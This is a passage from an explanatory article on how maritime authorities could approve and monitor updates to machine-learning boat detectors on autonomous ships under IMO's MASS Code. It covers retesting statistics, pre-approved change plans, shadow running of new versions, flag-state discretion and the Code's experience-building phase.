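**Freezing** the model is the simplest option for an authority, but it can keep a dangerous fault in use. Even after crews reported that a detector misses rowing boats, it would keep missing them on every ship with that version. A frozen model also cannot adapt to data drift, and the manufacturer may stop making the camera it was trained with.

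**Retesting** requires a lot of data if the authority wants evidence for each type of boat. Showing 99% recall takes 299 encounters, so testing with four types of boat in three kinds of weather would take 12 × 299 = 3,588 encounters. Developers can test a new detector on recordings from earlier trials instead of going back to sea. Recordings are less useful for testing a planner, because a different manoeuvre would have changed what happened next.

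Reusing the same recordings also weakens the test. A detector that misses just over 1% of boats has about a 5% chance of finding all 299. If developers try 20 such versions, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The authority could keep some recordings secret and replace them regularly. It could also require developers to report how many versions they tried.

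**Approving a planned range of changes** means agreeing which future updates are allowed before the first approval. The plan might allow developers to add training images but not to change the cameras or the type of network. It would specify the tests for each update and the results that would block it. The US Food and Drug Administration already authorises such plans for medical devices that use AI. The MASS Code contains no such scheme, but a flag state could agree to one under the provision for alternative approval processes.

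The plan needs to compare every update with the version that the authority first approved. If each update could instead lower recall for a type of boat by half a percentage point compared with the previous version, ten updates could lower recall by five points without breaking the rule.

**Monitoring in service** can start before the new version controls anything. The ship runs both versions, acts only on the old one and records each disagreement. Suppose a fleet meets 2,000 boats a year on a collision course, 100 of them rowing boats. If the new version no longer detects one in ten rowing boats, the fleet will record about ten such losses a year, the first after five weeks on average. A trial of a few days would probably not reveal the problem.

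These methods are safer in combination. A company could freeze the model between updates, test each new version on secret recordings, run it silently for some months and then install it on a few ships before the rest. Keeping the old version on board would let the company switch back quickly. But if crews had reported a serious fault in the old version, the ships would remain exposed to it during the months of silent running. The company could meanwhile slow the ships down or keep them away from places where rowing boats are common.

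### Who decides what is enough?

Supporters of goal-based rules point out that technology changes faster than treaties. A recall threshold set for today's cameras might make little sense for a ship that relies on a new type of radar. According to DNV's *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, the Code provides a common, structured basis for assessing new ways of operating ships. gCaptain (2026) describes the Code as a step beyond experimental approvals and individual arrangements with flag states, but not as permission for fleets of unmanned ships.

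Critics doubt that a common structure is enough. Leite Neves da Luz points out that the Code's legal significance will depend largely on how Administrations build it into their approvals and certificates. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* goes further and argues that several of the Code's principles cannot work in practice. It argues in part that keeping people central to operations may mean a ship is no longer autonomous as the Code defines the term.

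The discretion given to flag states is a particular problem for learned components because many authorities lack the expertise to judge them. At the May session, delegates noted that many developing countries have limited technical expertise and regulatory capacity for overseeing autonomous ships. A shipowner might register a ship wherever approval is easiest. If the ship later changes flag, its certificate lapses and the new authority must satisfy itself that the ship complies, but a lenient authority may again accept weak evidence.

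Updates make these differences harder to manage. A company whose ten ships sail under three flags may need three authorities to approve the same retrained detector. If one authority refuses, the fleet will run two versions, and evidence from one version will not fully apply to the other.

A common format for test results would reduce the problem without setting a single threshold for all ships. Suppliers could report recall by type of boat, distance and weather, along with the number of independent encounters. One authority might accept 95% recall for kayaks on a slow ship with a good thermal camera, while another might require 99% on a faster ship. With results in the same format, others could see what each authority had accepted and ask why.

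### What the experience-building phase could test

IMO has agreed to gather experience with the voluntary Code before it writes the mandatory one, but it has not yet decided how to gather that experience. In May, the working group ran out of time to discuss a framework. The next chance to discuss it is the committee's session on 14–18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). The draft tasks for that session include a reporting template and specifications for a shared data repository.

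Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry association One Sea has proposed standardised data collection and strict deadlines. Other participants warned against overburdening those who report. The road map provides for four summaries of the data and one comprehensive report. However, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), IMO can adopt the mandatory Code without completing the phase.

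The phase is too short to determine how often autonomous ships collide. Even if 100 ships took part from January 2027, they would accumulate only about 350 ship-years by July 2030, well short of the 600 collision-free ship-years in the earlier example. Leite Neves da Luz recommends testing both software updates that change the division of tasks and attempts to override the system under time pressure, and thinks near misses and failed interventions may be more informative than routine voyages.

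For learned components, each report would also need to give the type of boat and the distance at which the system detected it. After an update, ships could report which boats the old version had detected but the new one missed. If several fleets reported similar misses, IMO would have evidence for deciding which tests the mandatory Code should require after retraining.
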